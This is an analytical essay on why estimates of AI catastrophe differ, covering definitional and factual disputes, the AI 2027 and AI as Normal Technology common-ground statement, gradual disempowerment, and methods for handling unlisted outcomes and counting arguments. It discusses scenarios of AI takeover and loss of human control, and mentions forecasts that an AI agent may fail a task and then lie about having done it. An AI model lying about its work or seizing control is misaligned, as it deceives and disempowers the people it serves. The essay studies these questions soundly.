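The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, remains even when the word "doom" is banned. The book claims that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will almost certainly die. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, with perhaps another 8% for people using AI in ways that cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. A reader who counts both as doom would report about 10%. The estimates also differ because only the book's assumes that someone builds superintelligence. But differences in definitions or assumptions can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.6% and near certainty, unless the 2.6% reflects a belief that superintelligence is very unlikely.

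Christiano also had a dispute that was partly about words and partly about facts. A commenter put the risk at over 95% if efforts to govern AI were absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano replied that his own figure for a takeover, assuming no effort to prevent one, was about 50%. The commenter then explained that their figure assumed people might try hard but their measures would be insufficient for the actual risk. A high number is then almost true by definition, because measures that prevent a catastrophe are sufficient. The two still disagreed about how hard it would be to align a superintelligence, a question they could state without the words "doom" or "insufficient". The commenter was fairly confident that it would be dramatically harder than building one, and Christiano thought nobody yet knew.

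One forum writer prefers the term "violent misaligned AI takeover", meaning a takeover in which many people die or are harmed. The writer thinks a successful takeover would probably leave some people alive, though it could well kill billions. A researcher seemed to put the probability of extinction by 2032 at about one in a million. The forum writer asked whether this was because AGI would not exist by then, or because only much smarter systems could take over. Those two reasons would imply very different views about 2050.

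The hardest case is a future in which people live well but AI systems control nearly all the resources of the reachable universe. Colbourn and Barnett disagreed about something close to this. If two people stop using the word "doom", they can ask whether people in 2200 will be healthy and comfortable, and who will decide what happens to distant galaxies. If they agree on both answers, they can ask what the AI systems would do with those galaxies, for instance whether they would fill them with happy beings or with nothing of any worth. That is a factual question, and part of Colbourn's pessimism depended on the answer. If they agree about that too, they disagree only about how much the loss matters when everyone alive is content. This is a disagreement about values, even though they may have no simpler words for it.

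### What Ana and Ben mean by "control"

Ana's entry for survival without control needs the same check. Suppose that by 2055 companies and governments leave most of their important decisions to thousands of AI systems. Each system does a narrow range of work, but together they outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* raises a similar possibility, in which chief executives defer to many fairly narrow AI systems.

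Ana would put this world under "survival without control". Ben might put it under "AI as an ordinary technology" because no single system in it is better than people at everything. Their definition of advanced AI fits both readings because it leaves open whether one system has to do all the work.

So they ban "control" and "advanced AI", and each estimates the chance that by the end of 2060 AI systems will make most important decisions and people will be unable to take those decisions back. Ana again answers 16%. Ben could answer in three ways.

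Ben might say 10.8%, because he had put 10 percentage points' worth of these worlds under ordinary technology. The gap between him and Ana would then fall from 20-fold to about 1.5-fold, so most of it was verbal. His other estimates would change too. If he now counts these worlds as advanced AI and as catastrophes, his chance of arrival rises from 10% to 20% and his total for catastrophe from 1% to 11%. His chance of catastrophe given arrival becomes 11/20, or 55%, against Ana's 60%. They would then nearly agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be, where they had thought they differed 6-fold. They would still disagree about whether it will arrive, since her 80% is four times his 20%.

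Or he might say 10.8% but deny that this outcome is a catastrophe, since people in such a world could be rich, healthy and glad that they no longer have to make the decisions. His forecast would then be fairly close to Ana's, and they would disagree about values.

Ben's third possible answer is that people could always take the decisions back, because companies change suppliers and voters change laws. Suppose he believes this. His 0.8% then stands, the merged list needs no correction here, and the dispute is factual. The parties could study how often organisations have managed to stop using a system they depended on.

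### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

In April 2025 two groups published influential and apparently opposite forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described a rapid path to superintelligence, driven by AI systems that automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

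In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, they and Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement.

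The two groups agree on several forecasts. Both think AI will be at least as important as the internet, and both expect AI systems to match or beat human experts soon on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They also think that in 2029 an AI system told to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website might still sometimes fail, and then lie about having done it. On policy, both hold that aligning AI is an unsolved problem, that AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should examine the most capable systems, and that a secret and rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous.

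The statement's two most important points depend on the term "strong AGI". It defines this as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The first point is that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists. The second is that strong AGI would not be normal at all if people develop and deploy it within the next decade.

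These two points could hold even if the groups disagreed completely about the future. Suppose both give radical change a 95% chance if strong AGI arrives by 2035 and a 5% chance if it does not. One side gives strong AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and the other gives it 2%. (These numbers are invented, although the *AI 2027* group did call strong AGI within a decade more likely than not.) Their overall probabilities of radical change are

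0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%

The whole gap comes from the one number that the agreement leaves open.

The second point, that strong AGI would not have normal effects, also depends heavily on how strong AGI is defined. People usually keep their jobs when machines take over a task because they can switch to other tasks. Strong AGI is *by definition* at least as good at switching, so anyone who accepts the definition has little reason to expect normal effects. The first point, that AI will be normal until strong AGI arrives, has more factual content. It implies, for example, that automating one part of AI research will only modestly speed up the whole, because the other parts will hold it back. The *AI 2027* group qualified this point in a footnote, saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

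The statement also records the disagreements that remain. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it any time soon, and thought people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* group expected AI systems that automate AI research to improve themselves very quickly, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected a lack of real-world data and other outside bottlenecks to limit such systems. Both groups saw a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work, but disagreed about its size. Kapoor and Narayanan thought other kinds of control could provide much of the safety if alignment fell short, but the *AI 2027* group expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

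All these disputes would remain if the two groups stopped using the words "AGI" and "normal". They could still argue about how soon AI will be able to run a research laboratory, or whether it can learn to do so without years of trial and error in the outside world.

Some disputes about the word "normal" disappear once its meaning is clear. A participant in the discussion of *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* said that the word brings to mind smartphones, apps and autocorrect. But Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity, which is Level 8 on Silver's scale, and they expect that in the long run it could automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical ones. A reader who takes "normal" to mean "minor" is therefore rejecting a claim they never made. The word may still affect policy if it makes officials feel that AI needs no special attention, so critics have a reason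 to object to it even if they accept every forecast behind it.

The two groups also disagree about the concept of strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan regard it as a joint property of an AI system and its environment. On their view, asking when a laboratory will build strong AGI is a little like asking when a factory will build a popular car. The factory can build the car, but the car's popularity depends on what happens after it leaves the factory. The *AI 2027* group treats current systems as early signs of strong AGI, so they think it makes sense to ask when a company will build it.

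### What podcast guests disagree about

The joint statement covers six people. Truong and colleagues tried to diagnose disagreements on a larger scale, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. They collected 463 transcripts of interviews recorded between 2018 and April 2025, with 408 speakers. Two language models broke the speakers' arguments down into premises, and a third compared and merged the results. Each premise went into one of five classes: a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models also filled in unstated premises that a speaker needed to reach the conclusion.

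The team then paired each of the 26 optimistic arguments about extinction with each of the 43 pessimistic ones, which made 1,118 pairs. The models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of them. In each of these they looked for the "root", the earliest premise on which the two speakers split. They found that the speakers differed mainly over causes and forecasts, especially over whether people can design AI to behave as they want or whether it will develop properties its designers cannot anticipate. The team found no significant disagreement about moral values.

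A larger analysis by the same team covered 7,477 pairs of arguments about extinction and allowed each pair to have several roots. The table compares each kind of premise's share of the roots with a baseline, its share of all premises in the arguments. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two columns would match.

| Kind of premise | Baseline | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|
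| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present or past facts | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 11% |
| Definitions | 5% | 4% |

The first three rows are all factual disputes in the sense used here, and together they make up 85% of the roots. The method can detect disputes about values when speakers voice them. In a smaller debate about another kind of AI risk, value judgements made up about 30% of the roots.

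The 85% figure may be inaccurate. Truong and colleagues mention earlier research in which language models diagnosed the sources of a conflict nearly as well as people did but blamed beliefs about causes too often. Their main finding is in the direction that this error would produce. The first analysis identified definitions as roots more often than the baseline, but the larger one did not, so the share of verbal disputes seems to depend on the details of the method.

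The results for one pair changed considerably between the two analyses. In the first, the disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy had a single root, which the models classed as a dispute about present facts. LeCun holds that people can control AI through its design, and Yampolskiy holds that controlling superintelligence is impossible. In the larger analysis, the same two interviews had three roots: whether progress will be gradual enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies is evidence about failures that allow no second chance.

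Neither analysis traced the disagreement to definitions, but banning the word "control" suggests that it partly stems from them. In the second set of extracts, Yampolskiy argues that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety, which he compares to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. LeCun argues that engineers can make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines over decades. Nobody has guaranteed that a jet engine will never fail, so LeCun could accept Yampolskiy's claim and keep his own. They would still disagree about whether humanity could recover from one bad failure, which is a factual question.

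The finding about values has a different weakness. Speakers left more than 90% of their value judgements unsaid, and the models inferred them by assuming that the speaker was consistent. For example, they inferred that Yampolskiy thinks the destruction of humanity is bad. Almost everyone agrees with that, so a debate about extinction is unlikely to reveal differences in values. People are more likely to disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule is acceptable, as Barnett and Colbourn did, but a podcast guest who isn't asked about that has no reason to bring it up.

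The podcast's guests are not a random sample of people with opinions about AI, or even of experts, and about 88% of those who discussed AI's risks were men. There are also far fewer arguments than pairs, because each argument appears in many pairs. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, and the models judged whether resolving a root disagreement would resolve the rest. The study can therefore show which premises prominent speakers offer in public, but not how common each kind of disagreement is or what would change anyone's mind.

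### Why choosing a category involves beliefs about facts

The evidence so far suggests that most of the serious disputes are about facts. Much of the gap between two people's probabilities of "doom" can come from defining the word differently, but once it was clear what they meant, the two forecasting groups, Christiano and his critic, and most of the podcast pairs still disagreed about what advanced AI would do. Differences in values matter most for futures in which people survive and live well but are not in charge.

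Disagreements about words are harder to separate from the other two kinds, because people choose categories partly based on what they believe about the world. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish but grants that, unlike all other fish, it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator and a biologist can agree on every fact about whales. But the biologist has a reason to prefer "mammal", since knowing that an animal is a mammal allows many correct predictions about its body and its young. If mammals did not tend to share these traits, the category would be much less useful.

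How people categorize the outcomes of AI can depend on what they believe about the facts. Christiano separates takeover from mass death because he thinks AI systems that took over might care a little about people and leave them alive. Someone who is 99% sure that a takeover would kill everyone gains almost nothing from the distinction and may find it distracting. Kapoor and Narayanan define strong AGI by its environment as well as its design because they believe AI can reach that level only through long experience in the real world. If a laboratory built such a system without that experience, Kapoor and Narayanan would lose their main reason for the definition.

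It is hard for either side to adopt the other's categories, even for the sake of argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is so hard to find, and how difficult it is to understand one worldview while committed to another. Truong and colleagues cite research on teams which suggests that when people represent a situation differently, more information may not help, because each side interprets it in its own terms.

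People also choose categories to suit their purposes, so not every argument about categories is factual, and the four diagnoses remain distinct. An insurer may need to separate disasters that kill a million people from disasters that kill a billion, while a philosopher concerned only with humanity's long-term future may put both under "recoverable". They can agree about every probability and still need different lists. When Ana and Ben argue about whether a category is worth having, each should therefore state what they expect to be true of the things in it. If their expectations differ, they have found a factual dispute. If not, they can keep both categories and give a probability for each.

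## Leaving room for outcomes that nobody has listed

Ana and Ben's merged list contains every outcome that either of them thought of, but the actual outcome may be one that neither considered. Ana gives the two catch-all entries 5% in total, and Ben gives them 2%. They can't say what those entries contain, so they can do little to defend their numbers.

The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), called the simplified set of possibilities that a person reasons about a "small world". For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers only whether it will rain. Savage's small worlds leave out distinctions but still cover every possibility, since every possible day counts as rainy or dry. A list of AI outcomes can leave out distinctions too, but it can also have no entry for what actually happens, and that fault needs a different fix.

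### Why the catch-all is hard to use

To update on new evidence, a person asks how probable that evidence was under each outcome on the list. Ana can do this for the named outcomes but not for "something not on this list", because that could be almost any kind of world.

Suppose she observes something that had a 10% chance, on average, if one of her named outcomes is coming. Her 5% for the catch-all then becomes

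(0.05 × L) / (0.05 × L + 0.95 × 0.10)

where L is the probability of the observation if something unlisted is coming. If L is 1%, the catch-all falls to about 0.5%. If L is 90%, it rises to about 32%. Nothing Ana knows tells her which figure to use. She can still compare the named outcomes with each other. If the observation was three times as probable under extinction as under a good outcome, it triples the odds of extinction against the good outcome, whatever L is.

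Nineteenth-century physicists were in a similar position. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) points out that they had not even considered special relativity. One of them might have given 5% to "some theory that nobody has proposed yet", but he could not have said how likely it was, if that theory were true, that all observers would measure the same speed of light regardless of their own speed.

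Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all is well defined. "Something else" means every possibility except the listed ones, and a person who can't describe the missing possibilities has no clear idea what "every possibility" covers. They concede that people hold credences in vague claims all the time, and they allow catch-alls, but they deny that a rational person must have one.

Ana and Ben can accept all this and keep the entry, because it stops the named outcomes from adding up to 100%. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover outcomes they cannot now imagine and let that expectation affect their choices. The economists Grant and Quiggin have proposed basing the size of the entry on a person's past experience of limited awareness. Ana, for example, could count how often events fitted none of the options in forecasts she made ten years ago.

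### Adding an outcome and splitting one

Sooner or later, Ana and Ben will have to make room for an outcome that neither had listed. The best-known rule for doing so comes from *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013). One of the paper's examples is Columbus, who presumably considered drowning, turning back and reaching India, but could not have listed the discovery of a new continent.

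Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out some possibilities and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Karni and Vierø's rule runs this backwards. A new outcome takes its share from all the old ones in proportion, so that for any two old outcomes A and B

P(A) after / P(B) after = P(A) before / P(B) before

Suppose a person gives 70% to a good outcome and 30% to a catastrophe, then hears of a third outcome and gives it 20%. The old outcomes now share the remaining 80% in the same 7 to 3 ratio, so the good outcome gets 0.8 × 70% = 56% and the catastrophe gets 0.8 × 30% = 24%.

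The rule doesn't determine whether the new outcome should get a probability of 20% or 2%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify which prior to start from. The comparison is fair, but two people can still follow the rule and disagree by any amount about how likely the new outcome is.

The calculation is wrong if the new outcome was already included in one on the list. Suppose it is a future in which people are rich but have no say in how the world is run, and the person had been counting such futures as good without noticing. She has learned nothing about the catastrophe, so its probability should stay at 30%. The new outcome's 20% comes entirely out of the 70% she had given to good outcomes, which leaves 50% for the rest of them.

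The first case adds an outcome and the second splits one. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the difference with someone who expects tonight's film to be in French or German, and to be a thriller or a comedy. She adds an outcome if she realises that it could be a drama, but splits the outcomes she already had if she realises that the dialogue could be easy or difficult. Karni and Vierø's model has a separate result for splitting, in which the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the original outcome.

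The difference matters most when the new outcome is itself a catastrophe. In the table, the person gives it 20% in every row.

| Where the new outcome was before | Good | Catastrophe as first listed | New outcome | Total if the new outcome is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere on the list | 56% | 24% | 20% | 44% |
| Inside "good" | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Inside "catastrophe" | 70% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

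Her total for catastrophe can therefore rise by 14 points, rise by 20 or stay unchanged, even though she gives the new outcome the same probability each time. To find the right row, she can ask which entry she would have ticked if the new outcome had happened before she heard of it.

This person had no catch-all. On a list that has one, the probability for a truly new outcome comes out of the catch-all first. Suppose Ana gives 5% to unlisted outcomes, then hears of a new one and thinks it deserves 10%. Her catch-all was too small. She needs to take the other 5 points from her named outcomes, plus enough for a new catch-all, since finding one missing outcome is little reason to think the list is now complete.

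### Objections to keeping the old odds

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that no formal rule can tell the two operations apart. She compares two cases (this report adds the percentages for the new possibilities).

In the first, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. She knows that Bob, a tenant, lives there with his landlord, and gives each of them a 50% chance of being the singer. Then she realizes there might be a second tenant, and gives this person 10%. Bob and the landlord should remain equally likely, at 45% each, so her credence that the singer is *a tenant* rises from 50% to 55%.

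In the second, she is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed. She gives heads and tails 50% each, and thinks that the tails side always shows a lion. Then she learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead, and gives that outcome 10%. Heads should stay at 50%, and the lion should fall to 40%. It would be absurd to think a fair coin more likely to land tails because its tails side can have two designs.

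The two cases have the same logical form. "Bob" and "a tenant" seemed to be the same answer until the second tenant came up, just as "lion" and "tails" did until Stonehenge came up. Yet the guest should keep the odds between the landlord and Bob in the first case, and between heads and tails in the second. A rule based only on her old credences and the logical relations between the possibilities cannot give both answers. Mahtani is arguing against a general version of this rule, which the philosopher Richard Bradley defends. Karni and Vierø's own model avoids the problem by specifying which kind of discovery has occurred, but a person with a real list has to work that out.

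In Mahtani's view, this depends on the attitude a person already had to the possibility she had not consciously considered. A guest on her first visit to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet a second tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. This suggests that their expectations differed all along. Ana and Ben can likewise ask how surprised they would have been if the new outcome had simply happened.

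Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by separating two stages, in which a person first revises the list of outcomes and then extends her credences to it. On this view, the two cases show that we need a separate theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. In practice, Ana and Ben should agree on where a new outcome belongs before either states a probability.

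Steele and Stefánsson have a different objection, which applies even when everyone agrees that the outcome is new. Suppose your partner says she is working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with their being just warm friends, although you had considered both from the start. The odds between the two old possibilities change because the party would explain what you saw without an affair.

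A defender of the rule could say that you first became aware of the party, with the old odds intact, and immediately afterwards learned something. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happened after you became aware of the party that you could have learned from. They conclude that the old odds should stay the same only when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old possibilities compare.

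Hearing about a new AI outcome can easily give someone a reason to change the relative odds of the outcomes already listed. For example, someone who hears that people might slowly hand over their jobs and public offices to machines may decide that this would make a sudden takeover easier. She then has a reason to move the odds between "good" and "catastrophe" away from 7:3. The 56%, 24% and 20% are best treated as a default, which Ana or Ben can depart from by giving a reason of this kind.

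### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described in *Gradual Disempowerment* an outcome that they thought most discussions of AI risk had neglected. They wrote that those discussions largely concerned people misusing AI or AI systems abruptly seizing power. In their scenario, AI improves step by step without anyone seizing power, and people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because these no longer depend on human participation.

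Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work. They think the second reason is easy to underestimate because it has never been absent. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, their wages shrink, and so does the influence that came with them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and strikes stop working when employers can replace the strikers with AI.

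Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to notice and stop this outcome because each societal system weakens the defences of the others. For example, voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI can spend their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion. The researchers also argue that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions is not enough to prevent the outcome.

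The paper describes two forms of economic disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or welfare payments, but they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. Their living standards need not fall below today's. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative form an enormous loss of human potential.

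Only some earlier lists included this outcome. Carlsmith's six premises did not cover it, so a world that drifts into disempowerment without any AI system seeking power would fall within the 94.9% probability he gave to at least one premise being false. But Barnett had already listed it in 2023, as the comfortable retirement under AI control that he thought most likely. The paper named that future and described how it could come about.

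Ana already had an entry for survival without control and counted it as bad, so she can use the paper to split that entry, and her total for catastrophe need not change. Ben had no such entry before the lists were merged. If he had been counting prosperous powerlessness as ordinary technology, he has to split that entry, like the person whose 70% shrank to 50%. He is less likely to have counted absolute disempowerment there, since few people would call it ordinary, so he may also have to add it as a new entry.

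By August 2025, a catalogue of AI disasters, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), listed gradual loss of control as a risk in its own right. It describes this loss as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Its pathway runs from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who cannot afford to survive. This pathway covers only the absolute version of the outcome, so a list of outcomes taken from it would still omit the relative version, which is harder to notice.

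Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He welcomes their attention to politics and culture but thinks both treat technology as the cause of change and society as passive. All the feedback in them makes matters worse, and society moves towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although new technologies have often provoked conflict and people have often redirected them. He therefore considers the forecasts rather unlikely.

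Jedlička gives good reason to expect resistance, but he does not show that it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance has worked in the past because economies and states needed the people who were resisting. If they are right, opposition that begins while employers still need workers has a far better chance than opposition that begins afterwards. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to lower the probability of gradual disempowerment, but not to remove it from the list of possible outcomes. He also adds his own outcome to the list, a "social singularity", which is an upheaval that people bring about because they *expect* transformative AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

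### A lower and an upper figure

A catch-all requires people to assign a probability to their own ignorance. Lohn (2026) suggests reporting that ignorance separately in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The method comes from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory and replaces a single probability with two figures, Belief and Plausibility.

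Lohn explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. How likely is a star?

- At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence *for* a star supports a figure of 1/6, or about 17%. This is the Belief.
- At most four sides in six could have a star, because two are certainly blank. This gives 4/6, or about 67%, which is the Plausibility.
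- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate the probability as 1/3.

Belief in a claim measures the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is what remains of 100% after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

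Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the three numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. When there is no ignorance, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

In his merged list, Ben gives 1% to catastrophe (C), 97% to named outcomes without one (N), and 2% to the two catch-alls. If he counts only the catch-alls as ignorance, his Belief in catastrophe is 1% and his Plausibility is 3%. But his other numbers are partly guesswork too. Lohn allows for this by multiplying C and N by a reliability and moving the rest to ignorance. With Lohn's illustrative reliability of 30%, Ben's C falls to 0.3%, his N falls to 29.1%, and his ignorance rises to 70.6%. His Belief is then 0.3% and his Plausibility is 70.9%.

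His probability, C / (C + N), is about 1% in both cases. So when Ben says "1%", he may have strong evidence against catastrophe, or he may have little evidence, most of it also against. Ana would want to know which, because in the first case she has to overturn his evidence to change his mind, and in the second she only has to supply some.

Lohn makes a similar point about a study in which a group of sceptics gave AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and a group of concerned forecasters gave it 25%, a 250-fold gap. Both groups could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics' certainty that no catastrophe will happen is about 50% and the concerned group's is 0.15%. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the groups' reasons suggest that their Beliefs also differed, but nobody asked them the extra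 question that would have shown by how much.

The method gives up some of what makes a probability useful, most importantly guidance for bets and similar decisions. Suppose Ben advises a government on a safeguard that costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage. At a probability of 1%, the safeguard saves $0.5 billion on average and isn't worth its price. At 0.3% it saves $0.15 billion, and at 70.9% it saves over $35 billion. Given only the probabilities 0.3% and 70.9%, Ben can't recommend for or against the safeguard until someone decides how cautious to be, and his recommendation will depend mostly on that decision.

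A high Plausibility can also alarm people for no good reason. At a reliability of 30%, Ben's Plausibility for *no* catastrophe is 99.7%. Great ignorance makes nearly every outcome plausible, so a Plausibility of 70.9% means little without the Belief. Lohn suggests that large Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, but the figures alone would not justify it.

Combining several experts' assessments creates another difficulty. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%, because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both figures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation in results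 an important shortcoming. He also warns against always reading the two figures as the lowest and highest possible probability, because combining conflicting evidence can make that interpretation invalid.

Lohn replies to such complaints that the change is mainly meant to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to improve accuracy. He grants that experts would be guessing at these figures too, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. Ben can therefore keep his 1% for decisions that need a single number, and use the other two figures to tell Ana how much of it rests on evidence.

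## Checking probabilities that come from counting possibilities

Suppose Ben concedes that he has little evidence for his 1%. Ana may answer that ignorance is a reason to expect a catastrophe. She would argue that few of the goals an advanced AI could have would be good for people, so someone with no idea which goal it will have should expect a bad one.

Her argument, at its strongest, begins with the enormous number of goals an AI system could pursue, from making paperclips to proving theorems. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, with air, water and food, and living well takes much more. A system that reshaped the world to serve some unrelated goal would have no reason to preserve those conditions, and it could destroy them without any hostility to people. The argument also applies to states of the world, because most ways of arranging the matter on the Earth's surface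 include no living people.

Ana's argument doesn't require every goal to be equally likely. Suppose one goal in a million suits people, and developers make each suitable goal a thousand times as likely as each unsuitable one. The chance of a suitable goal is still only about 0.1%. To raise that chance to one half, developers would have to make each suitable goal a million times as likely as each unsuitable one.

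The phrase "one goal in a million" is problematic because the figure depends on what someone decides to count as a single goal.

### The trouble with equal weights

Ana is relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that a person with no reason to think any possibility more likely than another *ought* to give them all equal probability. This is a stronger claim than the observation that people drift towards equal probabilities without meaning to. The table applies the principle to four lists of possible outcomes of advanced AI.

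| Entries on the list | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| "Fine" and "catastrophe" | 1/2 = 50% |
| "Fine" and four routes to catastrophe | 4/5 = 80% |
| Nine ways of being fine and "catastrophe" | 1/10 = 10% |
| Nine ways of being fine and four routes to catastrophe | 4/13 ≈ 31% |

All four lists cover the same futures, and switching from one to another adds no information about AI. The probability therefore depends on how the person writing the list chooses to divide up those futures.

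The principle works for coins and dice, which makes it seem reasonable. Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that people make dice so that each side comes up a sixth of the time, and that people would use something else to make random decisions if ordinary coins were unfair. The principle fails even for dice when it is applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, because dice almost never end up balanced on a corner. Many philosophers conclude that the principle is false.

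Counting possibilities is hard to avoid altogether, though. Carlsmith describes a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Someone who knows nothing else would sensibly give each resident a probability of about 0.1%. Counting households would give different numbers, but the murder has one culprit, which is a reason to count people. Someone who counts the possible goals of an AI system needs a similar reason for dividing them one way rather than another.

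### Bertrand's problem and maximum entropy

Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible doesn't help, as the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889. He considered a chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, drawn at random. He asked how likely it is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if it is closer. There are three natural ways to pick a chord.

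- **Pick its two ends.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first end. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
- **Pick its distance from the centre.** Choose any radius, choose a point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
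- **Pick its midpoint.** Choose any point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies inside a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has (1/2)² of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all its possibilities as equally likely, but the first counts positions of the chord's endpoints, the second counts its distances from the centre, and the third counts positions of its midpoint. The problem has a single answer once someone specifies how the chord is produced. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins the tips of two spinning pointers that stop at random, and 1/4 if a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere in the circle marks the chord's midpoint.

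The same thing happens with goals. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that an AI system will give some share of its concern to people's welfare, and that things will go well if the share is at least a tenth. If all shares from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the chance of a good outcome is 90%. But they may be unsure even of the order of magnitude, and treat each of the six tenfold ranges between a millionth and one as equally likely. Only the top range is good enough, so the chance is 1/6, or about 17%. Both calculations are meant to assume nothing about the share.

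A more technical rule, maximum entropy, may seem to avoid the choice. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The rule is to adopt the most spread-out probabilities (those with the highest entropy) that fit the evidence. If Ana and Ben had evidence that put catastrophe at 30%, but none about its four routes, the rule would give 70% to a good outcome and 7.5% to each route. This is a sensible way to fill in the details. But with no evidence, the rule gives every entry the same probability, which produces the same 50%, 80% and 10% as before.

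For a continuous quantity such as the share of concern, the formula gives different answers depending on whether one writes down the share or its logarithm. The usual repair compares the probabilities with a base measure *m*, a set of weights chosen beforehand:

H = −Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ / mᵢ)

The answer then no longer depends on how one writes the quantity. But with no other information, this entropy is highest when pᵢ = mᵢ, so the rule returns the weights that someone put in. Evidence can move the probabilities away from those weights, but the weights themselves have to come from outside the rule.

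### Counting the goals of a scheming AI

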